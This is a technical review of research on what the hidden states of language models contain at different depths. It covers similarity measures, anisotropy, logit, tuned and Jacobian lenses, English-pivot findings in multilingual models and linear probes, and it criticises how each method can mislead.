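Even with better data, this experiment wouldn't justify the names of the phases. The sentences state facts and pose no problem to solve, so grouping by topic in the middle layers shows that the states carry the topic, not that the model is reasoning. As for decoding, the states for French and Chinese must differ by the last layer in any model that predicts well, because a model reading French text has to give high logits to French tokens at most positions. The experiment can show how early this difference begins. It can't separate the language the model reads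 from the language it is about to write, because they are the same in every sentence. Ng supports the labels with separate causal evidence from tests that run some middle layers twice.

### What distorts a cosine between sentences

Because of anisotropy, cosines between hidden states are high even for unrelated sentences. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measures anisotropy as Kawin Ethayarajh did in 2019, by the expected cosine between two randomly chosen tokens, and then calculates how much each coordinate contributes to that cosine. A few "rogue" dimensions dominated the sum, so anisotropy was not a property of the whole space. For example, if vectors have 4,095 coordinates with unrelated values of typical size 1, and one coordinate that is always 200, any two of them have a cosine of about 0.91 even though they share only that one value.

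Centring removes a constant like this, but not a large coordinate that varies. If the value is 150 for half of the sentences and 250 for the rest, centring turns it into −50 or 50. The cosine between two sentences is then about 0.38 if they are in the same half and −0.38 if they are not, so a single coordinate still determines which sentences look alike. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found that certain outlier dimensions made it harder to find matching sentences across languages in models such as XLM-R, an older multilingual model. Ng's centring removes the shared mean but does not correct for these dimensions.

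Centring can also create patterns. In the test with two English and two Chinese sentences, the centred cosines were positive for translations and negative for sentences in the same language, and Ng concluded that the model was "actively separating" content from language. But if four vectors of equal length add up to zero, their six cosines must add up to −2, so when the two pairs of translations have high cosines, the other four cosines must be negative on average. The same constraint applies to the test with Python and LaTeX. Ng takes the negative cosines between pairs that share neither topic nor format as confirmation that the model keeps meanings apart, but these cosines must be negative on average when those in both other groups are positive.

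A sentence has many tokens, so researchers must also decide which states represent it. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's state can draw on the whole sentence. But all of Ng's sentences end in a full stop, and the Chinese, Japanese and Hindi ones use different marks from the rest, so comparing last-token states would partly mean comparing punctuation. In the earlier test, Ng pooled the states of all tokens, which avoids this problem but loses word order.

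Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured how much this choice matters in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They represented each sentence by the hidden states of its last few tokens, either laid end to end or averaged. Some pairs of sentences had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Their similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when the hidden states were laid end to end, and averaging lowered it at every layer. Averaging raised the similarity of paraphrases, because they express the same meaning in a different order. A study that averages tokens will therefore tend to find more organisation by meaning than one that keeps them in order.

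Ng's post plots the 64 sentences in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The sentences group by language in the early layers, by topic in the middle ones and by language again near the top. Ng infers that the model "dissolves" the concept of language and later rebuilds it, but a two-dimensional plot cannot show this. Eight equally distant clusters span seven dimensions. If topics vary slightly more than languages, the first two components can both capture differences between topics, and the plot will then show no differences between languages. A small change in how much each varies can switch the plot from grouping by topic to grouping by language, or the reverse. Hidden language differences would fit the results of Martins and Dunn, whose probes could identify the language at every layer tested in the much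 smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

### Similarity measures that ignore a fixed language vector

Other studies disagree about when translations move apart. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an analysis of multilingual models in which correlations between languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then fell, much as in Ng's plots. But Acevedo and colleagues found hardly any decline before the end in DeepSeek-V3. The similarity of paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle, and clearly lower again only at the last layer. English sentences and their translations into six languages behaved in much the same way. They had thought that output-oriented layers might show lower similarity, but suggest instead that the network carries the meaning almost to the end. The pattern is not universal, since in Gemma 3 12B similarity rose earlier and then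 dipped.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve grade-school maths problems separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and compared the hidden states at the last token of the reasoning. Similarity between languages peaked 88% to 100% of the way up the layers in four models, but about 31% of the way up in the fifth, Phi-3-mini.

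Much of the disagreement may come from the use of different measures. Bogdanov and Huang used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which centres the states for each language, makes a table of how similar every problem is to every other, and compares the tables. Acevedo and colleagues checked whether the nearest neighbour of a sentence in one set was also a near neighbour in the matching set. Both methods compare relations within one language with relations within another, whereas Ng compared French states with Chinese ones directly.

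Suppose that the late layers add one fixed vector to every French state and another to every Chinese state:

```
state  =  content part  +  language vector
```

The languages would separate in Ng's measure. CKA would not change, because centring each language removes its vector, and neither would neighbour ranks, because distances within a language stay the same. So the states can group by language near the top while the arrangement of meanings within each group stays the same. The late layers would then add a language feature to the content without converting it into something else. This differs from the usual picture of decoding, and although no study here tests it directly, all three results are compatible with it.

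Acevedo and colleagues found some evidence that content is at least partly a separate additive component of the hidden state. They averaged the states of a sentence's six translations and removed the direction of that average from the states of the English original and its paraphrase. This made the two states much less similar, mostly in the middle layers. Removing the average of an unrelated sentence's translations had a smaller effect.

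The late peak in the maths experiment may also have a simpler cause. Bogdanov and Huang compared the token just before a numerical answer, using the same format in every language, so the late states may be similar because the models are about to write nearly the same thing. The comparison includes only problems that a model solved in all six languages, between 60 and 202 of the 250. Greater similarity did not reliably mean that features could be swapped between languages without disturbing the output.

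### Late changes when the language stays the same

Several studies find changes near the top layers without using several languages, which would be unexpected if those layers specialised in choosing a language. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026), a follow-up to Ng's work, compares layers by CKA because the average state at each layer distorts plain cosines. It applies the method to Qwen3.6-27B's answers to 100 maths problems and 100 philosophy questions. On the maths problems, a clustering algorithm grouped the layers into 0–18, 19–49 and 50–62, with the last layer on its own. The boundary at layer 50 of 64 is close to the start of Ng's decoding phase in Qwen3.5-27B, although the experiment did not vary the language. The similarity matrices for the two subjects were nearly the same, with a correlation above 0.97.

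This counts against a purely multilingual explanation, but it is weak evidence for sharp phases. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, and any slowly changing sum would produce contiguous blocks. The algorithm had to return six clusters, which the post then grouped into four phases. Reading the same matrix by eye gave a final block of only eight or nine layers.

Another measure counts how many independent ways the states vary. Hidden states in a 4,096-dimensional space may lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, and this smaller number is their intrinsic dimension. One can estimate it from distances. On a surface with *d* dimensions, the number of points within a distance *r* grows in proportion to *r* to the power *d*, so the distances from a point to its *k*-th and 2*k*-th neighbours satisfy

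```
r₂ₖ / rₖ  ≈  2^(1/d)
```

The ratio is about 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.07 for ten. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used an estimator of this kind on five models with 32 layers each. They applied it to last-token states for sets of 10,000 20-token text fragments from books, Wikipedia and a broad web corpus. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten. Its peak extended from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four models and from layer 17 to 23 in OPT-6.7B. The dimension stayed low when the words were shuffled, and untrained models had no peak, so the peak depends on learned processing of coherent text.

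Around this peak, simple properties such as sentence length became harder to recover from the states, while performance on syntactic and semantic tasks improved. This supports the idea that the middle layers hold an abstract description of the text. There is less evidence about the late layers. All five models had a second peak near the end, which was usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo-7B. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse this second peak. A late rise in dimension could come from states spreading out to predict many different tokens, but measuring the dimension alone is not enough to identify the cause.

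The best-known evidence that middle layers carry meaning comes from embeddings, vectors that stand for whole texts in search and classification. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) took embeddings from every layer of several models and scored them on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle, and it would not fall there so consistently by chance. A small improvement alone would prove little, because the best of many layers, picked after seeing the scores, can never do worse than the last layer.

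Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training objective. This makes sense because the final state has to rank the possible next tokens and need not keep two texts on the same topic close together. The late layers may still contain the meaning when they score worse, but in a form that a distance or a simple classifier uses less well. For example, a few large dimensions can distort a distance even when no information has been lost.

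The result also doesn't show that late layers translate meaning into words. Skean and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, which fills in masked words, and in Mamba, which is not a transformer. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) reviews similar findings for images. For example, the middle layers gave better features for classification in networks trained to colour pictures and in iGPT, which generates images piece by piece. These image models don't produce words, but like language models, they have a final layer fitted to a narrow training task. That is enough to explain why the middle layers make better embeddings.

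Whether the middle layers appear to compress or expand hidden states can depend on what researchers compare. Skean and colleagues also report that left-to-right models compress their states in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues found high dimension. Both findings can hold because Skean and colleagues measured how evenly the tokens of a single prompt spread over the available directions, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how many ways thousands of fragments differ from one another. The tokens within each prompt can crowd together while the prompts remain very different. Skean and colleagues' measure also uses uncentred states, so one token with a very long vector could produce much of the compression.

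### Predicting one model's states from another's

The comparisons above look for shared structure within a model. Csordás and colleagues looked for it between models, to find out whether a deeper model does new kinds of computation in its extra layers or spreads the same computation over more of them. They took Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B, which share a tokeniser, and trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. The score was the relative error,

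```
error  =  ‖h(14B) − f(h(1.5B))‖ / ‖h(14B)‖
```

where *f* is the linear map. Layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best, so a plot of the errors shows a clear diagonal. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is more likely a stretched-out version of the small one than a model that does entirely new computations. If so, its late layers would do the same work as the late layers of the small model in finer steps, with no additional stage at the end.

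Some of the accuracy may come from the part that all states share rather than from computation, because the error is measured relative to the full length of the state, including that part. If the 14B model's states had as much in common as Ng's figures suggest for Qwen3.5-27B, a map that always returned the average state would have an error of only about 0.39. This could explain why some layers were easier to predict than others whatever the source layer, but not the diagonal, because the average state is an equally good guess from every layer of the small model.

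A linear map with many coordinates can also fit its training data too easily, so only its error on new text is informative. *Similarity of neural networks representations* cites a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues which implies that a regression score is meaningless once the states have at least as many coordinates as there are samples, because a linear map can then fit any target.

The diagonal could appear even if the two models use different algorithms. Both receive the same tokens and predict nearly the same next tokens. If both shift gradually from the current token to the next, as Voita and colleagues described, and do so at similar rates, their states will match best at equal fractions of their depth. Predicting one model's states from the other's shows that they hold similar information at similar depths. Testing for shared computation would require changing that information in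 both models and comparing the effects.

Layers at the same relative depth also don't always correspond across models. Csordás and colleagues tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, because training the maps took 80 days of GPU time. Cheng and colleagues compared models from different families and found that their high-dimensional phases matched one another, regardless of depth. Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B both have 32 layers, but the phase is mostly over by layer 20 in Pythia and starts only around layer 17 in OPT. The states that correspond most closely in these two models are therefore at quite different depths.

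## Reading intermediate states as words

Similarity scores can show that two hidden states are alike, but not what either contains. For that, researchers often use a "lens", which turns a hidden state from an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words. The idea that late layers put a finished meaning into words comes largely from these lists. In several models, the English word for a concept ranks first in the middle layers, and the French or Chinese word overtakes it only near the end.

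### Three lenses

The oldest of these methods, the logit lens, treats an intermediate state as if it were the last one:

```
logit lens:   softmax(Norm(hₗ) W)
```

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* found intermediate predictions that were wrong but understandable. After "an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and only in later layers "oregressive", the correct continuation.

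As the post points out, the lens isn't guaranteed to give a sensible readout, because a model could rotate the stream at every layer and still compute the same output. Such rotations are unlikely because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

Still, the same direction can mean different things at different depths. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "cat" with the column (1, 0) and "dog" with the column (0, 1), and the remaining layers always swap the two coordinates. These layers turn a state of (0, 3) into (3, 0), so the model outputs "cat", but the logit lens applied to (0, 3) gives "dog".

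The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. In the form used by Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, it is

```
tuned lens:   softmax(Norm(hₗ (I + Aₗ) + bₗ) W)
```

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Researchers train the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the example, the lens would learn to swap the coordinates and would correctly show "cat". But it can also score well without using the state. If most texts continue with "cat", setting bₗ to (50, 0) gives a good guess for almost any state.

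*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures what a state does instead of training a correction to match the output. The Jacobian matrix here describes how the final states of a token and of the tokens after it respond to small changes in that token's hidden state at an earlier layer. The J-lens averages this matrix over 1,000 stretches of text:

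```
Jₗ        =  average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over texts, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t
J-lens:      softmax(Norm(hₗ Jₗ) W)
```

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one context and leaves the words that a state tends to make the model output, now or later. It also gives each word a lens vector at each layer, which is the direction a state has to move to raise that word's score.

The three lenses can give different readouts of the same states. In one of Anthropic's test prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars to reach the answer, "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at increasing depth. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments of words in lower layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers.

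On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the J-lens recovered that step most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably. But the tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth, and the J-lens predicted it worst through most of the network. The choice of lens therefore partly determines how early the output seems to appear in a study.

### English words inside Llama-2

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to test whether Llama-2 uses English in its intermediate layers when neither the question nor the answer is in English. About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word for the model to translate. In the other two tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill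 a gap in a Chinese sentence. Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could read one probability for the Chinese answer and one for the English answer at every layer.

In translation and gap-filling, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle and declined, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly and jumped in the last five layers. This happened in all three sizes of Llama-2. When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, the lens gave almost uniform probabilities up to layer 40, English led from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese led from layer 71.

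"Do Llamas Work in English?" deliberately avoids the tuned lens. That lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it would have decoded an English-leaning state as Chinese and hidden the effect being tested.

Only part of this sequence is informative. The Chinese word had to be the most probable at the last layer, because there the logit lens gives the model's output. But the English word could have stayed improbable throughout, or the Chinese word could have risen first. In the repetition task, Chinese did rise alongside English, whereas in the other languages English still rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser explains this difference, because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones.

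The English phase does not mean that Llama-2 first writes an English answer and then translates it. To measure how much of a state bears on the choice of token at all, Wendler and colleagues defined its token energy,

```
energy²  =  average of cos²(hₗ, wₜ) over tokens t  /  average of cos²(wₛ, wₜ) over pairs of tokens
```

where wₜ is the unembedding column of token t. A typical column scores about 100% by this measure. The states of the 80-layer model scored about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of a middle state therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the logits, and the logit lens can't see what they contain.

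Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold a concept that merely lies closer to its English word than to its Chinese one, along with information about the context and the target language. In their account, the last ten layers then map the concept to a word and discard what the prediction does not need. The low energy in the middle layers fits the first part of this account. The evidence that the last layers discard information is weaker, since even the final states have far less energy than a typical token. Either much of the other information remains, or the energy measure, which averages over all 32,000 tokens, misses directions that matter for only a few of them.

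### Models with other training languages

English does not dominate the middle layers of every model. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to three models translating single words from English into Chinese. In Llama 3.1-8B, which was trained mostly on English, English led until the final layers. In Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, English also led, but several other languages became active in layers 20 to 27. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Chinese, Chinese led in most layers.

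This test is weaker evidence than the one on Llama-2 that a model passes through English, because the English word is already in the prompt. But Chinese-LLaMA-2, which descends from the Llama-2 family that Wendler and colleagues studied, writes Chinese without a late switch from English. Its developers also added about 20,000 tokens to the vocabulary, which changes the lens as well as the model. Even so, a late switch seems to depend on a mismatch between the output language and the dominant training language, and not every model needs one to write Chinese.

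*OpenSeal* (2026) tracked the pattern during the training of two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which was trained only on texts paired with their translations. On Chinese gap-filling, English led around layer 24 and Chinese increasingly took over in deeper layers at successive checkpoints. In the other model, which was trained on multilingual text, English was generally weaker, especially in layers 30 and 31.

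The English words that a lens shows in the middle layers are sometimes function words, which carry little of a sentence's content, rather than the English name of the concept. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured the total probability of different classes of tokens while a model translated from English. When the target was Norwegian, the probability of Latin-script tokens rose from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.94 at layer 19. The probability of English function words peaked at 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens was at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The model seems to default to English and Latin script first and switch to the requested language later. Activation patching located the changes at mostly the same layers.

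In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), two models for Japanese, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, had similar curves through most of their layers on English science questions. Their readouts diverged only in the last few layers, turning to English tokens in Swallow and to non-English tokens in CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese. The language may be chosen in those last layers, or it may be chosen earlier and held in directions that the logit lens does not detect. The paper describes lens evidence as suggestive, not causal, and suggests that the Japanese reasoning starts in fairly shallow layers. It also had to count Japanese and Chinese together because they share many characters. Those shared characters might also explain some of the Japanese that Trinley and colleagues saw when Aya-23 was writing Chinese.

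*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a model's internal language. For a given model and method, the results changed little with the subject of the text or the list of candidate languages. However, the curves across layers could differ substantially between models, so the layer numbers from Llama-2 can't be assumed to apply to other models.

### Early, workspace and motor layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

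Anthropic's researchers applied the J-lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they numbered by percentage depth from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 33, the readouts are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they often name concepts that appear neither in the prompt nor in the output. The researchers call this region the workspace, after a theory of how the brain shares information among its parts. Near layer 92, the readouts switch to the next token, and the researchers call the layers from there on the "motor" layers.

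In one example, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", the J-lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then switched in the final layers to "edly", the rest of "crookedly". In such tests, the target concept almost never appeared without such an instruction in the prompt.

Four statistics support the division:

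| Statistic | First third | Workspace layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's predicted token | near zero | slow rise | steep jump |
| How far a few words stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | near zero | high | falls |
| How often the same top word persists at nearby tokens | near chance | high | falls towards chance |
| Share of the available dimensions that the lens vectors span | small | large | rises a little more |

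The researchers also used CKA to compare the lens vectors of every pair of layers. The layers grouped by similarity into an early block, a long middle block and a small late block, though the transitions were more gradual in some models.

A separate experiment tested where in the workspace the model needs a concept to name it. In one example, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without mentioning it. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and removed the lens vector for "France" from some layers. Across 63 such items, removing the concept's vector from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to name the concept, whichever question it had to answer. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 had little effect on naming, but the model failed about five times as often when it had to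 avoid the concept.

The effect of the late removal is unsurprising, because a lens vector is by definition a direction that tends to raise a word's score, and few layers remain near the end that could restore that score. The result for the earlier layers could have come out differently, since those vectors are defined the same way. That result suggests that later layers can supply the word again when the earlier vector is missing. The late removal stopped at layer 92, so its effect indicates that naming already depends on layers below the motor region.

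Some reasoning also continues into the last layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the J-lens readout around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The output can therefore appear late in the readout while the model is still working out the answer, as well as when it is putting a known answer into words.

### How much of the motor region follows from the method

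Every lens in this family must converge on the output at the end. For the logit lens this is immediate. For the J-lens, it follows from the way layers add to the stream. If Dₖ describes how the update of layer k responds to small changes in its input, the effect of a state on the final state of the same token is

```
(I + Dₗ) (I + Dₗ₊₁) ⋯ (I + D_last)
```

Moving the readout one layer later removes one factor from the Jacobian. When no factors are left, the Jacobian is the identity and the J-lens becomes the logit lens. Averaging over later tokens only rescales the identity, and normalisation removes the scale. In the version used for Sonnet 4.5, this happens one layer early because the target is the second-to-last layer. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that layer specialises in calibrating the prediction.

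The end values in the table are therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned. At the end, the top word has to match the predicted token almost everywhere. It also has to stop persisting across positions, since a model rarely predicts the same token at several positions in a row. The lens vectors have to span as many dimensions as the unembedding, and the logits have to stand out as much as the model's ordinary logits. Only two of the 25 evenly spaced measurements lie above layer 92, one at about 96 and one at the end, 100. The paper acknowledges that this sampling makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

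The architecture also causes some of the shift from lasting concepts to the next token. A hidden state can affect later tokens only through the remaining attention sublayers. As these run out, the average behind the J-lens contains less about later tokens, until only the effect on the next token is left. This is a real limit on what late states can do, but it would hold in any standard transformer.

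The method does not determine the content of the workspace layers, whose readouts could have been noise, like those of the first third, or could have drifted smoothly towards the output. The lateness of the switch is also informative, because unspoken concepts remain prominent up to about layer 92, even though the J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same word already have an average cosine of around 0.7 by about layer 58. The results for the MLP sublayers could also have turned out differently. In the workspace, these sublayers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but much less in the final layers.

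However, the model may settle on its next token before layer 92. The tuned lens often shows that token much earlier, and the J-lens is the worst of the three at detecting it. The paper calls its placement of the boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and gives no principled definition separating workspace from motor representations. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the J-lens detects something significant but warns against reading too much into post-hoc analysis.

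A test that does not use the J-lens supports the boundary at layer 38 but not the one at layer 92. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which one input embedding was a blend of two countries, and measured where the hidden state lay between the states for the two pure inputs. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it lay close to the state for one country or the other. The change between them stayed about equally sharp in all later layers, with no second transition near layer 92.

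Evidence from other models is limited. A commentary that Anthropic invited from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure to replicate on GPT-2, a much older model.

### From the current token to the next

A token's stream starts as the embedding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, tried to find where the change happens. They used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so that the logit lens can show the input token as well as the output. On 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they counted how often each of the two was among the lens's top five tokens. They also measured how far a state had moved from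 one to the other:

```
position  =  (hₗ − e_in) · (e_out − e_in)  /  ‖e_out − e_in‖²
```

Here e_in and e_out are the embeddings of the current and next tokens, and the position is 0 at e_in and 1 at e_out. The shift occurred around layer 17, about 65% of the way through the model. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar transitions at other depths.

A shift must occur somewhere because the architecture fixes the start and training fixes the end, but its depth and shape can vary. In GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* found that the readout stopped resembling the input almost immediately after the first layer, although GPT-2 also uses the same embeddings for input and output. In Gemma, the readout showed the input token in the early layers, mostly unrelated tokens in the middle, and then the next token. Lys and colleagues found no sharp boundary, and tokens in the same sentence switched at different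 depths. In one passage, the lens still showed "musical" at that token's position in layer 20, long after it had stopped showing "into" and "of" at theirs.

They also tested whether leftover information about the input token hurts the prediction. They trained small GPT-2-style models that could learn to shrink the existing residual stream before adding a layer's update. The models learned to do this almost only at the last layer, and scores on four benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This fits the idea that some information about the input token still interferes with the prediction at the last layer. But shrinking the stream also gives the last update more weight, which could help for other reasons.

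Lombardo and colleagues tracked the prediction through the layers without assuming that the logit lens can read it. They trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used each layer's correction matrix Aₗ to find the directions that the lens changes most, and compared these with the next layer's. Across the layers, the similarity rose, stayed roughly level and then fell, which they interpret as three phases covering on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. In their account, the early layers set up several candidate tokens, the middle layers raise one above the others, and the late layers write that token in the format of the unembedding.

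The number of phases is partly set by the procedure, which looks for exactly one breakpoint in each half of the stack. The late fall in similarity may also come from the lens. The ideal correction at the last layer is zero, so the matrix Aₗ should be small near it, and its leading directions may reflect random quirks of the lens's training more than anything in the model. Because the comparison ignores the size of Aₗ, it would give those quirks as much weight as real structure.

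Measurements that don't rely on the correction matrices also support a distinct late phase. Updates grew up to ten times longer in the last phase, and the absolute value of the update cosine was highest there in all eight models. Csordás and colleagues also saw updates grow again in the last few layers of Llama.

The most useful comparison applies two lenses to the same states. In the middle phase, the tuned lens came to rank the final token first at about 56% of positions, while the logit lens did so at only 3% to 10%. In the last phase, the logit lens reached 30% to 50%. Much of the late "appearance" of the output in these models is therefore a change of format. The state already contained enough information to predict the token, but not in the coordinates the unembedding uses.

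However, the tuned lens can exaggerate how early that information is present. Lombardo and colleagues report that as early as layer 1, it gives the top rank to the token the model finally predicts at between a fifth and a third of positions, and they infer that the prediction is there but hidden. But the state at that depth still mostly reflects the current token, and a map trained on 226 million tokens can itself learn which tokens usually follow which. Anthropic's researchers found that in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from bₗ, a vector that is the same for every input.

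## What linear probes find in late layers

A linear probe can test for any property researchers can label, such as the language of a sentence or the date it mentions, whereas a lens turns every hidden state into words. Several claims about late layers rest on how probe accuracy changes with depth.

### Training a probe at every layer

To train probes, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves the hidden states after each layer. Every text needs one vector per layer, which can be the state at a chosen token or the average over all tokens. The probe is a linear function of that vector:

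```
for labels:    P(label k)  =  softmax(hₗ Vₗ + cₗ)ₖ
for numbers:   estimate    =  hₗ Vₗ + cₗ
```

Training changes only Vₗ and cₗ, not the language model. The researcher scores the probe on new texts, then trains another probe at the next layer. The score is usually accuracy when the probe predicts labels and R² when it predicts numbers. R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average.

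The curve of probe scores against depth depends partly on how researchers prepare the hidden states. This matters because they often use the curve to infer where the model processes a property, and a peak or rise near the top suggests to them that the late layers handle it. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 probes on four models to sort 215 prompts into 16 categories. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others, but the exact order changed with the preparation. The rank correlation with the order from standardised states was only 0.287 for raw states and 0.101 for states scaled to the same length. Bouwens therefore compares only broad early, middle and late stages.

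How the states are prepared for probing matters partly because the residual stream grows. Most training procedures penalise large probe weights. If a layer only doubled the length of every state, a probe could give the same output with weights half as large, so the penalty would restrict it less and its accuracy could rise. Standardising the states at each layer prevents this.

### Why a rising curve does not mean new information

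A model computes the states of each layer from those of the layer below, and the lowest ones from the text. So no layer can contain more information about the text than the layer before it. If Hₗ stands for the states of all tokens at layer *l*, then

```
I(property; Hₗ₊₁)  ≤  I(property; Hₗ)  ≤  I(property; text)
```

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. The knowledge in the model's weights is no exception, because the inequality concerns an ideal decoder, which could apply the same knowledge itself.

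A layer can make a property easier for a linear probe to read without adding any information about it. Suppose that a state has two coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they are equal. The two coordinates determine the answer, but a linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right. If an MLP writes their product into a third coordinate, a linear probe can get all four right, raising its accuracy from 75% to 100%.

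The MLP's computation is still useful because the next sublayer begins with linear maps, which can use the product more directly than the two separate coordinates. A rising probe accuracy curve can therefore be evidence that the layers in between computed something. It does not show whether the model's output depends on the result or whether the property became readable as a side effect.

A drop in probe accuracy from one layer to the next is harder to interpret, because the layer may have destroyed the information or only made it harder for a linear probe to read. Bouwens found a late drop in Mistral-7B, which could have either cause.

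For a single token, the inequality holds only if the earlier tokens stay the same. Otherwise, attention can add information to the token's state from elsewhere in the text. For example, Martins and Dunn put a French sentence in front of each of their strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. They averaged only the string's states and checked which language's average state, or centroid, was closest. Without the French sentence, none of the strings was closest to French in the first eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B. With it, 15.5% were closest to French after the first layer, 94% after the fourth and all of them after the fifth. The words of the string were the same, so the change had to come from the French context.

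The distances are less reliable in the late layers. At layer 15 of 16, every string was closest to the French centroid, including those that followed a Spanish or Portuguese sentence or no sentence at all, so distance there must reflect something other than language. It may reflect the difference between short news sentences and the parliamentary speeches from which Martins and Dunn computed the centroids.

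### Does language information concentrate in late layers?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about where language information is. *CLaS-Bench* (January 2026), which compares methods for switching the language of a model's output, includes probes for 32 languages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each of the model's 32 layers, a separate probe for each language distinguished it from a mixture of the others, with 100,000 samples per class. Accuracy was above 99% from layer 14 onwards. The vectors representing different languages also diverged in direction across the layers and were least similar in layers 22 to 32. Neurons that respond mostly to one language were most common in layers 24 to 28. *CLaS-Bench* concludes that language-specific information concentrates in the later layers, while early layers encode features that do not depend on language.

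Martins and Dunn reported in October that a sentence's language can be recovered at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained one classifier per layer to choose among about 200 languages, using 5,000 sentences per language and keeping a fifth of them for testing. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a language's sentences that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions of that language that are correct. Averaged over the languages, F1 was highest at the first layer, at 0.91, and never fell below 0.88, its value at the last layer.

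In all the studies, linear probes easily identify a text's language from late layers, as must be possible at the final layer of any model that predicts text well. The results for early layers differ, and much of the difference could come from what each probe received as input.

Martins and Dunn averaged the states of all the tokens in a sentence. Before the first layer, these states are just token embeddings, and a linear score for an average is the average of the scores:

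```
mean(e₁, …, e_T) · v  =  mean(e₁ · v, …, e_T · v)
```

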